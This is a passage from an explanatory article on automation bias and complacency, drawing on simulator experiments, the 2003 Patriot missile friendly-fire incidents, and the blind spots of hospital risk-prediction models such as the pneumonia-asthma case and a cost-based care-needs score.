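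For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this effect complacency.

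Some people in the constant-reliability groups had automation that was constantly poor. They had plenty of failures to learn from, so the result can't simply mean that people stop checking a machine because it works well. Steady performance, even if poor, may lead people to check in a fixed routine, while a change in performance may prompt them to look more closely. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't establish it, because it recorded which failures people detected but not why they missed the rest.

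In a further condition, monitoring was the only task, and people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This shows that the failures were not hard to see. People had trouble when they also had to steer and manage fuel. An organisation that tests an aid by asking staff only to check its output may therefore overestimate how many errors they will catch during ordinary work.

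### Students with and without an aid

Parasuraman and colleagues compared one kind of automation with another. Finding out whether an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have noticed also requires a group without the aid. The experiment described earlier, in which students underrated a monitoring aid and still deferred to it, was designed to make that comparison. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the results in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka gives the details in the NASA report.

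Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving circle. They also watched four gauges and pressed a button when one moved into its red zone. If a participant did not respond, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Participants pressed another button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

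Half of the students had the aid, which announced events and gave instructions in a corner of the screen. The others had only the gauges and the map. The experimenters warned the aided group that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The same screen showed all the evidence needed to catch these failures.

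The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Across all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses than students without it. The published abstract, however, reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated that gap as a warning about cockpit design. The table combines Skitka's averages to show where the difference comes from.

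| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| The aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The figure of 6.00 is an inference. The unaided students had no aid to give them wrong instructions, and Skitka's total for their group adds up only if they received full marks on these events. The scoring also differs between the rows. On the six events without a prompt, any response counted as noticing the event, even pressing the wrong button, while on the 88 ordinary events only the right response counted. This partly explains why the unaided group appears so much better on the six than on the 88. The comparison between the two groups on the six events is still fair, because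 both were scored the same way.

So the aid produced about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. It does more harm than good if an error at one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error at an ordinary event. A designer would want to know how the harms compare in a real aircraft, which a count of errors doesn't show.

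After the flights, the aided students answered questions about the aid. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). Those who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong followed fewer (correlation −0.44). According to Skitka's summary, the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlation with estimated failures points to the opposite. This correlation doesn't show that scepticism prevented errors, because a student who checked every instruction would follow fewer wrong ones and also discover more of them, so the checking could have caused the higher estimate.

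The experiment didn't record where the students looked, and a log of button presses can't show why a student followed a wrong instruction. She may never have glanced at the gauge, she may have looked at it without taking in the reading, or she may have read it correctly and still followed the aid.

### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

Because students in a laboratory have little at stake and no training to fall back on, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots of aircraft with "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. During simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without any alert, so the pilots could make an omission error. The system also displayed a false warning of an engine fire.

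Aviation Today reports that the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, which they could have used to test that warning, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway.

The shutdown by itself is weak evidence of bias, because most airliners can fly on one engine and a fire that the crew ignores could destroy the aircraft. A pilot who considers an ignored fire 19 times as bad as a needless shutdown should, by the threshold formula from the skin check, shut down the engine once the probability of fire reaches 5%. The probability might still be above 5% when several normal indicators appear beside the warning. To show that the pilots were wrong, a researcher would need to estimate the chance of a fire given everything on the display, and how bad each mistake would be.

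The pilots' later accounts are more informative. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who had checked the other indicators and shut down the engine as a precaution would have no need to recall signs of fire. The false memories suggest that some pilots had not taken in what the display showed, but these memories may also have formed after the decision, as pilots filled in what a fire normally looks like.

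### Accountability, second crew members and instructions to check

In Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots, telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But when the researchers went back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case an airline would gain little by trying to make other pilots feel accountable.

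Accountability had more effect on students. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study, participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to a failure to consider other information and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement. The results for pilots and students may differ partly because professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instructions add little, while students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody.

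Aircraft usually carry two pilots, and the NASA report includes a test of whether the second reduces errors. Of the 144 students in the test, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone.

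Skitka also varied the training. Some students heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others heard that they had to. A third group heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the screen showed the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
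|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, and about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the description of the errors reliably reduced how often students followed wrong instructions, and those who had heard it still followed 43% of them. Neither the training nor the "Verify" prompt changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

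This training covered only the users' own tendencies. Nobody told the students which events the aid was likely to miss or why, and its failures followed no pattern they could have worked out from its design, so they had to check everything all the time. Experimenters have since tried teaching people about a machine's weaknesses, sometimes by letting them see it fail during practice.

### A flight planner that treated the forecast as certain

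Experiments on flight planning came closer to this problem because the aid's bad advice resulted from its design. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave airline pilots a computer system for changing a route during a flight, for instance when storms had developed ahead. The system showed the weather and the planned route on a map and calculated consequences such as fuel use and arrival time. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) extended the analysis and also drew on work with airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and follow their progress.

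The researchers compared three versions of the system:

- In the sketching version, the planner drew a new route on the map and the computer worked out its consequences.
- In the constraint version, the planner could also state requirements, such as a limit on turbulence, and ask the computer to find the best route that met them.
- In the automatic version, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, using requirements that the designers had set. The planner could still change the requirements or draw another route.

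All of the planners could see the weather and try out alternatives. The computer did more for some planners than for others, and some saw its answer before they had begun to think about the problem.

In some scenarios the computer's route was poor because its route-finding program treated the weather forecast as certain. A route that stayed clear of the storms' predicted positions met all of the program's requirements, even if a small change in the storms' movement would put the aircraft in danger. Experienced planners leave a margin and keep an alternative in reserve because they know that storms move and grow in ways forecasters don't expect, but the program had no way to value that margin.

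An invented example shows how such an omission can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a route through a gap between two storms uses 500 kilograms less fuel than a detour around both, but there is a 20% chance that the gap will close and force the aircraft to turn back, burning an extra 5,000 kilograms. That risk adds an average of 1,000 kilograms (20% of 5,000) to the gap route, so the detour is better even before anyone considers safety. A program that sets the chance of closure at zero will choose the gap every time, even though it calculates the fuel for each route correctly.

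Planners who saw the computer's poor route at the start were more likely to choose it than those who had to work out their own. Seeing it early also affected what they examined. To sketch a route, a planner has to study the weather across the whole region, and may notice how close the storms are and which way they are moving. A planner who starts with a finished route can just check that route. She may correctly confirm that it avoids every storm on the map, but never look for the safer route further south.

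The proposal influenced which evidence the planner collected, and she then used that evidence to judge the proposal. This makes the problem harder to fix by telling people to check the computer's work, because they may check it carefully but only against the part of the map it drew their attention to.

Smith and his colleagues called such systems "brittle", meaning that they perform well in the situations their designers foresaw and badly outside them. Removing the computer's suggestions would not clearly have helped, since the computer can search far more routes than a person can. One alternative is for the planner to form a view first and then see the computer's critique of it or the computer's own suggestion, much as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. This takes time that a busy dispatcher may not have.

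A planner could also use a single fact about the design, that the program treats the forecast as certain. She would then know that its routes are reliable on a calm day and need a second look when storms are near. In the student experiment no such fact was available. But the flight-planning studies did not test whether telling people about the program's assumption would have led them to reject its poor routes. Experienced planners already knew that forecasts are uncertain. They also needed to realise that the program had ignored the uncertainty, and to remember this when looking at a route that seemed fine.

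### Attention as a common cause

For years, researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately. Complacency research mostly concerned people who supervised a machine, as in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, while automation bias research concerned people who received advice from one. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both and argued that they overlap because attention is central to each.

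In their account, a person doing several tasks at once directs her limited attention to those that seem to need it most, and a task that a machine handles well seems to need little. Usually nothing goes wrong, so she becomes more confident in looking away and does it more often. Noticing a failure can interrupt this cycle, but the less she looks, the fewer failures she notices.

The same shift can produce both kinds of error. A person who doesn't look at the gauge misses a problem if the aid gives no prompt, and doesn't see that the gauge contradicts the aid if its instruction is wrong. The account also explains why people in the 1993 experiment missed so many failures when they had to steer and manage fuel as well, but did well when they only had to monitor.

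Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based account explains less about people who look at the contrary evidence and still follow the aid. It does cover cases in which a person looks at a reading without processing it. But some commission errors may come from a considered belief that the aid is more reliable, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded in 2000. A person with that belief could pay full attention to the gauge and still defer to the aid. Learning that the gauge is more reliable than the aid might help her, but more time or fewer duties would not.

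Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. However, Skitka's description of the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors by about a third compared with the weakest instructions.

### When rare checking is sensible

Researchers now apply the idea of automation bias to AI tools in healthcare, law and public administration, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies from these fields. As the idea spreads, it matters more what counts as evidence of a bias. *Attention and Complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) objects that many experiments had not shown one. An operator with other work should only rarely check a machine that rarely fails, so she will miss some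 failures. An experimenter who counts only the misses will call her complacent, even though she has divided her attention as well as anyone could.

A simple model of inspection, which is not theirs, shows how far this can go. Suppose each check costs *c*, failures occur *f* times an hour, and every hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs *h*. An operator who checks every *T* hours spends *c* ÷ *T* per hour on checking. A failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, which costs *f* × *h* × *T* ÷ 2 per hour. The total is lowest when

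*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*f* × *h*))

Suppose an hour of unnoticed failure is 60 times as bad as having to make one check. The best interval between checks is then about 11 minutes if the machine fails once an hour, and about 110 minutes if it fails once in 100 hours. A person who checks the more reliable machine only once in nearly two hours is following the best policy under these assumptions, though she may appear careless.

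The formula applies to failures that last until someone finds them, but in the student experiment, gauges returned to normal after ten seconds. To be sure of catching every event, a participant had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 400 times over the 4,000 seconds of the eight flights. Four of the six events without a prompt involved gauges, so only about one look in 100 would have revealed something the aid had missed. A student who also had to attend to a joystick could reasonably have decided not to check that often.

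Skitka's results count against this defence. The unaided students noticed 97% of the same six events, and the aided students did not steer significantly better. The aided students also rated the experiment just as difficult and said they had tried just as hard. If they had been saving attention for a better use, their steering or their ratings should have shown some benefit. This suggests real under-monitoring but doesn't prove it, because the experimenters never told the students how many missed events a given improvement in steering was worth, so there was no agreed standard for how often to look.

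Moray and Inagaki's objection is weaker for commission errors. When the aid indicates that a particular gauge is in the red, the student can check with one glance at that gauge instead of continually scanning the whole screen. In that experiment, six glances in 100 would have revealed a wrong instruction, compared with about one in 100 for gauge events without a prompt. In many clinics and offices, though, checking a recommendation means reading a long file, so each check takes much longer.

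To show that people check an aid too little, a study therefore has to record what they look at and when, for instance by tracking their eyes or making them open each source of information separately. It also has to state how often the aid fails, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed failure does, and use these to calculate how often a sensible person would check. Participants need to know these quantities too, or have enough practice to learn them. A participant who checks less often than the calculated rate is under-monitoring, even if she happens to miss nothing.

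After a commission error, immediately asking people what the gauge showed helps to separate those who overlooked a reading that contradicted the aid from those who noticed it but trusted the aid more. A record of where they looked is not enough to tell these apart, because someone can look at a gauge without registering it. Their answers also need checking against the display, since Mosier's pilots remembered fire indications that had never appeared.

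## Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war of 2003

In March 2003, a US Army Patriot system in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. In the simulator studies, people who followed a machine's bad advice usually had the evidence against it on the same screen, but the Patriot crew had much less evidence available. Official inquiries later established much of what the crew saw and some of what the Army had taught them.

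A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the crew sit, and missile launchers. Its software tracks objects in the air, classifies each one and marks it with a symbol on the crew's display. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must authorise each launch, so Patriot is a decision aid in the ordinary sense. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stop it.

### The loss of the Tornado

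The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a UK Board of Inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was at 17,938 feet, had just begun its descent, and was following the published procedures for speed and height.

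The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up a British Tornado jet. The software compared the jet's flight path and other characteristics with preprogrammed criteria. Its descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the display showed one heading directly at the battery.

The crew could also check electronically whether an aircraft was friendly. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on the ground sends a signal to the aircraft, and a device on board replies automatically. The battery got no reply from the Tornado, and the UK Board found something wrong at both ends:

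- In Mode 4, which is encrypted, the battery's equipment worked but the Tornado's did not. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen didn't know about it.
- In Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, the battery could not check anyone, because nobody had loaded the codes.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the war's Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken identification. The Tornado incident was presumably one of these, since the UK Board described the crew as launching the missile.

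The software had already used the missing reply when it classified the aircraft as a missile, and a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification. So a crew member who treated the missile symbol and the missing reply as separate signs of danger would have counted the missing reply twice, as the nurse did with past hospital admissions. The UK Board did not report how the crew reasoned.

It named eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Informing the crew better would have removed only some of these causes.

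### The loss of the F/A-18

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's later work on how alert Patriot operators were. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how commanders responded to the Tornado's loss. They wanted a second look before any launch, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries switch their launchers to standby. Nothing could fire until someone switched the launchers back to ready.

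In early April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 where the missile should have been, and the pilot died.

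Hawley writes that the director either didn't know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias.

To avoid this mistake, the director needed to know only how two settings combined, which is far easier to learn than how the software classifies a track. But the standby procedure was less than two weeks old. Commanders had introduced it to guard against misplaced trust in the software, and it created a new way to misunderstand the system.

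### What the Tornado's attackers needed to know

The table lists three facts that would have given the Patriot crew reason to doubt the missile symbol.

| Fact | Situation in Kuwait | What the inquiries found about teaching |
|---|---|---|
| A descending aircraft can meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile | The criteria covered missiles from all over the world | Training concentrated on generic threats, and neglected Iraqi ones and false alarms |
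| A battery cut off from the network sees only part of the air traffic | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US | No published finding |
| A missing IFF reply can result from a fault or from missing codes | Both problems were present | No direct finding, but crews learned to trust the software |

The UK Board concluded that the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Ding cites a more serious claim by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who says operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. If Scharre is right, the operators were unaware of a blind spot that the Army knew about. Neither inquiry's published summary confirms his claim.

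Unlike the other gaps, the battery's isolation must have been known to the crew, because their communications equipment hadn't arrived. They could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The UK Board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. It also suspected that poor communications had made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes, in which case the missing equipment removed two checks, the wider air picture and Mode 1. The crew may not have realised how much less they should trust the symbol as a result.

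The US inquiry, by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found the same isolation on a larger scale. Patriot batteries, Navy ships and radar aircraft often lacked the links to share what they detected, and a battery could be "very much alone". The board reported that people tend to assume such sharing is routine.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 of the IFF system had "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had shown this before the war. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests had found communications problems in identifying friend and foe as early as the 1990s. The weakness was therefore known, but that doesn't establish that instructors had told crews what to conclude from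 a missing reply.

Patriot crews could have estimated the risk to friendly aircraft with simple arithmetic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, which is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. If, hypothetically, identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on 1% of flights, about 45 friendly aircraft would fail to reply for each missile engaged. Most of them would not fly like a missile, but more of them would match the system's criteria for a missile if those criteria were broad.

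Patriot's combat record was little help in judging this risk. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Hawley counts 11 engagements, and the other two, or 18%, killed friendly airmen. Only one of the 11, the Tornado shootdown, involved a supposed anti-radiation missile. A crew could therefore have good reason to trust the system against ballistic missiles but no evidence of how well it recognised anti-radiation missiles.

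They would have learned more from the system's original purpose. Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many more aircraft, where the software is more likely to misclassify something. Hawley had warned against the automatic mode before Patriot entered service, and in 1992 he wrote a paper on the general problem for the Army's air defence specialists. The Army, confident after using Patriot against Iraqi missiles in 1991, ignored him. It then reduced its crews' training and experience.

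The UK Board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained", but Hawley writes that the training course was too short for such a complex system and aimed mainly to certify people for duty. An Army inquiry criticised the course's reliance on "rote drills". A soldier could complete it without having to decide whether the system's classification was wrong. Crews also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so even someone who knew about the IFF problem would have had to go against their training to use that knowledge.

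### Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system

In a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system. Both can identify targets and launch missiles without a human decision. Their automatic modes are nearly the same, but the Army and the Navy use them differently.

| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
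|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favours decisions by the crew |
| Who identifies a track | Mainly the software | Several qualified sailors, even when the software could do it |
| Training | Drills, with an emphasis on trusting the system | Continuous study, with responsibility on the crew |
| IFF | Crews learned to trust the system as a whole | A 1991 manual warned that the equipment might be malfunctioning |

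Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can make automation bias more or less likely. The Navy manual is a good example of teaching users about a blind spot. It told crews that if a contact gave no IFF reply, they should get as many air units as possible onto it, which would give them evidence from outside the system. But if time was short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who had learned this rule would know the equipment was fallible but, with a minute to decide, would still treat the Tornado as hostile.

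The comparison also can't show how much difference knowledge makes, because Patriot and Aegis differ in too many other ways. The Navy assigns more people to each decision, so one sailor can catch another's mistake even if neither knows more than a Patriot operator. Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which Hawley says arrive too fast for people to handle each step. The war also put some 60 Patriot batteries under very heavy friendly air traffic. Kahn and colleagues give no equivalent figure for Aegis, so accident counts for the two systems reveal little about how often their crews make mistakes.

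In 1988 the Aegis crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They had about four minutes to decide, were fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of a possible attack. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case in which people who had learned to be sceptical of a system failed to use correct information from it. But the manual they quote came out three years after the shooting, so it isn't evidence of what the crew had learned.

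Ding puts more emphasis on the design of Aegis. The display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued for such an indicator and lost. By one account, the software also gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. If so, they needed to know that track numbers could change without warning, which they could not have learned from general scepticism about automation.

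The *Vincennes* crew also had little experience of using Aegis under stress, so the Navy's case differs from the Army's in crew experience as well as in doctrine and mission. To isolate the effect of knowing Patriot's blind spots, the Army would have to teach them to some crews, give other crews only the standard course, and test both groups on the same simulated attacks.

### Whether knowledge can help in one minute

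Ding argues that even more experienced operators probably could not have done much to reduce the risk of accidents like the Tornado shootdown, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the software. He blames a development process in which operators could comment on a system only when it was nearly finished, by which time it was too late or too expensive to change the design.

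The crew had few ways to check the symbol. They could not see the aircraft at night, its IFF was broken, and they had no data link of their own. An operator who knew all three facts in the table might have doubted the symbol and still been unable to tell what it represented. With a missile apparently heading for the battery, doubt alone might not have stopped a launch.

According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire. The crew could have seen that waiting was useful without proving the classification wrong, if they had known that an aircraft coming in to land would soon stop flying like a missile.

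Waiting also has a cost, because a real missile would be getting closer. Suppose the crew give a probability *p* that the track is a real missile. Let *B* be the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft and *L* the harm of a missile hitting the battery. If they wait 20 seconds, there is a chance *r* that the software will reclassify a friendly aircraft, but their chance of stopping a real missile falls by *d*. If they will fire should the symbol remain, and a shot at an aircraft always hits, waiting is better when

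(1 − *p*) × *r* × *B* > *p* × *d* × *L*

As an invented example, suppose the two harms are equal, *r* is 80% and *d* is 10 percentage points. The crew should wait unless they are more than about 89% sure that the missile is real. If *d* is 50 points instead, that threshold drops to about 62%. The UK Board didn't publish how long a delay would have been needed or how much of the minute the crew used. If reclassification would have taken 50 seconds, even a cautious crew might not have been able to wait safely.

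Nobody can work this out in a control station with a missile apparently on its way. Officers could do it in advance and give crews a simple rule, such as how long to hold fire on a lone track when IFF is unreliable and friendly aircraft are nearby. The Army instead taught crews to engage early. Officers could also tighten the classification criteria or make sure that every battery has its IFF codes. Someone must understand the system's blind spots in advance to do any of this, but that person need not be the operator.

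A rule that suits one kind of attack may be dangerous in another. Hawley accepts that people must leave most of the work to the automation in a mass missile attack, and that operators who interfere too much could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy attacks but was a poor match for a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force prohibited Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them.

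The Army changed its training afterwards. Instructors now present incidents like those of 2003 and show trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially in situations they hadn't seen or trained for. Hawley gives no error rates from before and after the change, so the training may have helped with familiar cases. After 35 years of working with Patriot, he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising such a system.

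## Hospital risk scores for pneumonia, sepsis and care needs

Engineers wrote Patriot's classification criteria, so an officer with access to them could have read them and asked whether they were too broad. Many hospital risk scores instead come from models that developers fit to old patient records, and they can do this without knowing which patterns a model uses. Researchers have found serious blind spots in models for pneumonia, care needs and sepsis, all of which had done reasonably well in their developers' tests.

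### Asthma and death from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose many adjustable numbers nobody can read as reasons. On one group of patients, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler formula that adds up weighted inputs.

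The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, but one of its rules surprised the team: a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but those the team asked about the rule thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project.

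Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care because staff knew they were in danger. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. The pneumonia risk model's inputs described patients on arrival and left out their later treatment, so the model linked the low death rate to asthma. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to send home could have taken away the care that was keeping these patients alive.

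Testing the model on new patients from the same records would not have revealed the problem. In an invented example, 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die after intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The model gives asthma patients a risk of 6%. This exactly matches the death rate among the asthma patients whom the developers kept out of training, because hospitals sent them to intensive care too. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a risk below 8%, 25% of its asthma patients will die.

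A clinician needed to know that the model predicted death after the care hospitals usually gave, while her decision depended on the risk without that care. She might have found a low score odd for someone with asthma, but she couldn't have told how much asthma had contributed, because age, blood tests and X-ray findings also affect the score. The developers could find the pattern because they had readable rules and could ask doctors about them. A clinician who knew what the model predicted could have expected misleading scores for any group that hospitals treat early or intensively, even if nobody had told her about asthma.

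The project's researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it. But they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

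Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that was both readable and accurate. In outline it is:

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*(age) + *f*(asthma) + … + terms for some pairs of inputs

Each *f* is a separate curve that a doctor can inspect. The curve for age, for example, gives an 86-year-old a value of about 0.35. Adding 0.35 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which raises a 10% risk to about 14%. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression's 0.843.

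The new model also contained the asthma pattern, and its curves showed two more that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but the curves show only correlations and couldn't confirm this.

An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The records don't show how far to raise it, because few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment. Withholding that treatment to find out would be unethical, so the expert has to rely on medical judgement.

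Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model is correct for a health insurer, even without the repair. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally receive, and the model predicts that.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score whose target, unlike the pneumonia project's, was not an outcome that doctors cared about. US health systems used the score to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and more appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the US each year.

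The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

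The cause was that the developers had trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. The model didn't use race as an input, but the costs it was trained to predict already reflected the difference in spending.

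Checking the score against its own target would not have exposed this. In the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and care for White patients $34,059, so the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Cost was also a common target. The Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it.

To measure how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

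| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, while that group's share of all costs fell by only about four percentage points. A count of conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since it weights mild and severe illnesses equally. A hospital that mainly wanted to budget for expensive patients could reasonably keep cost as the target.

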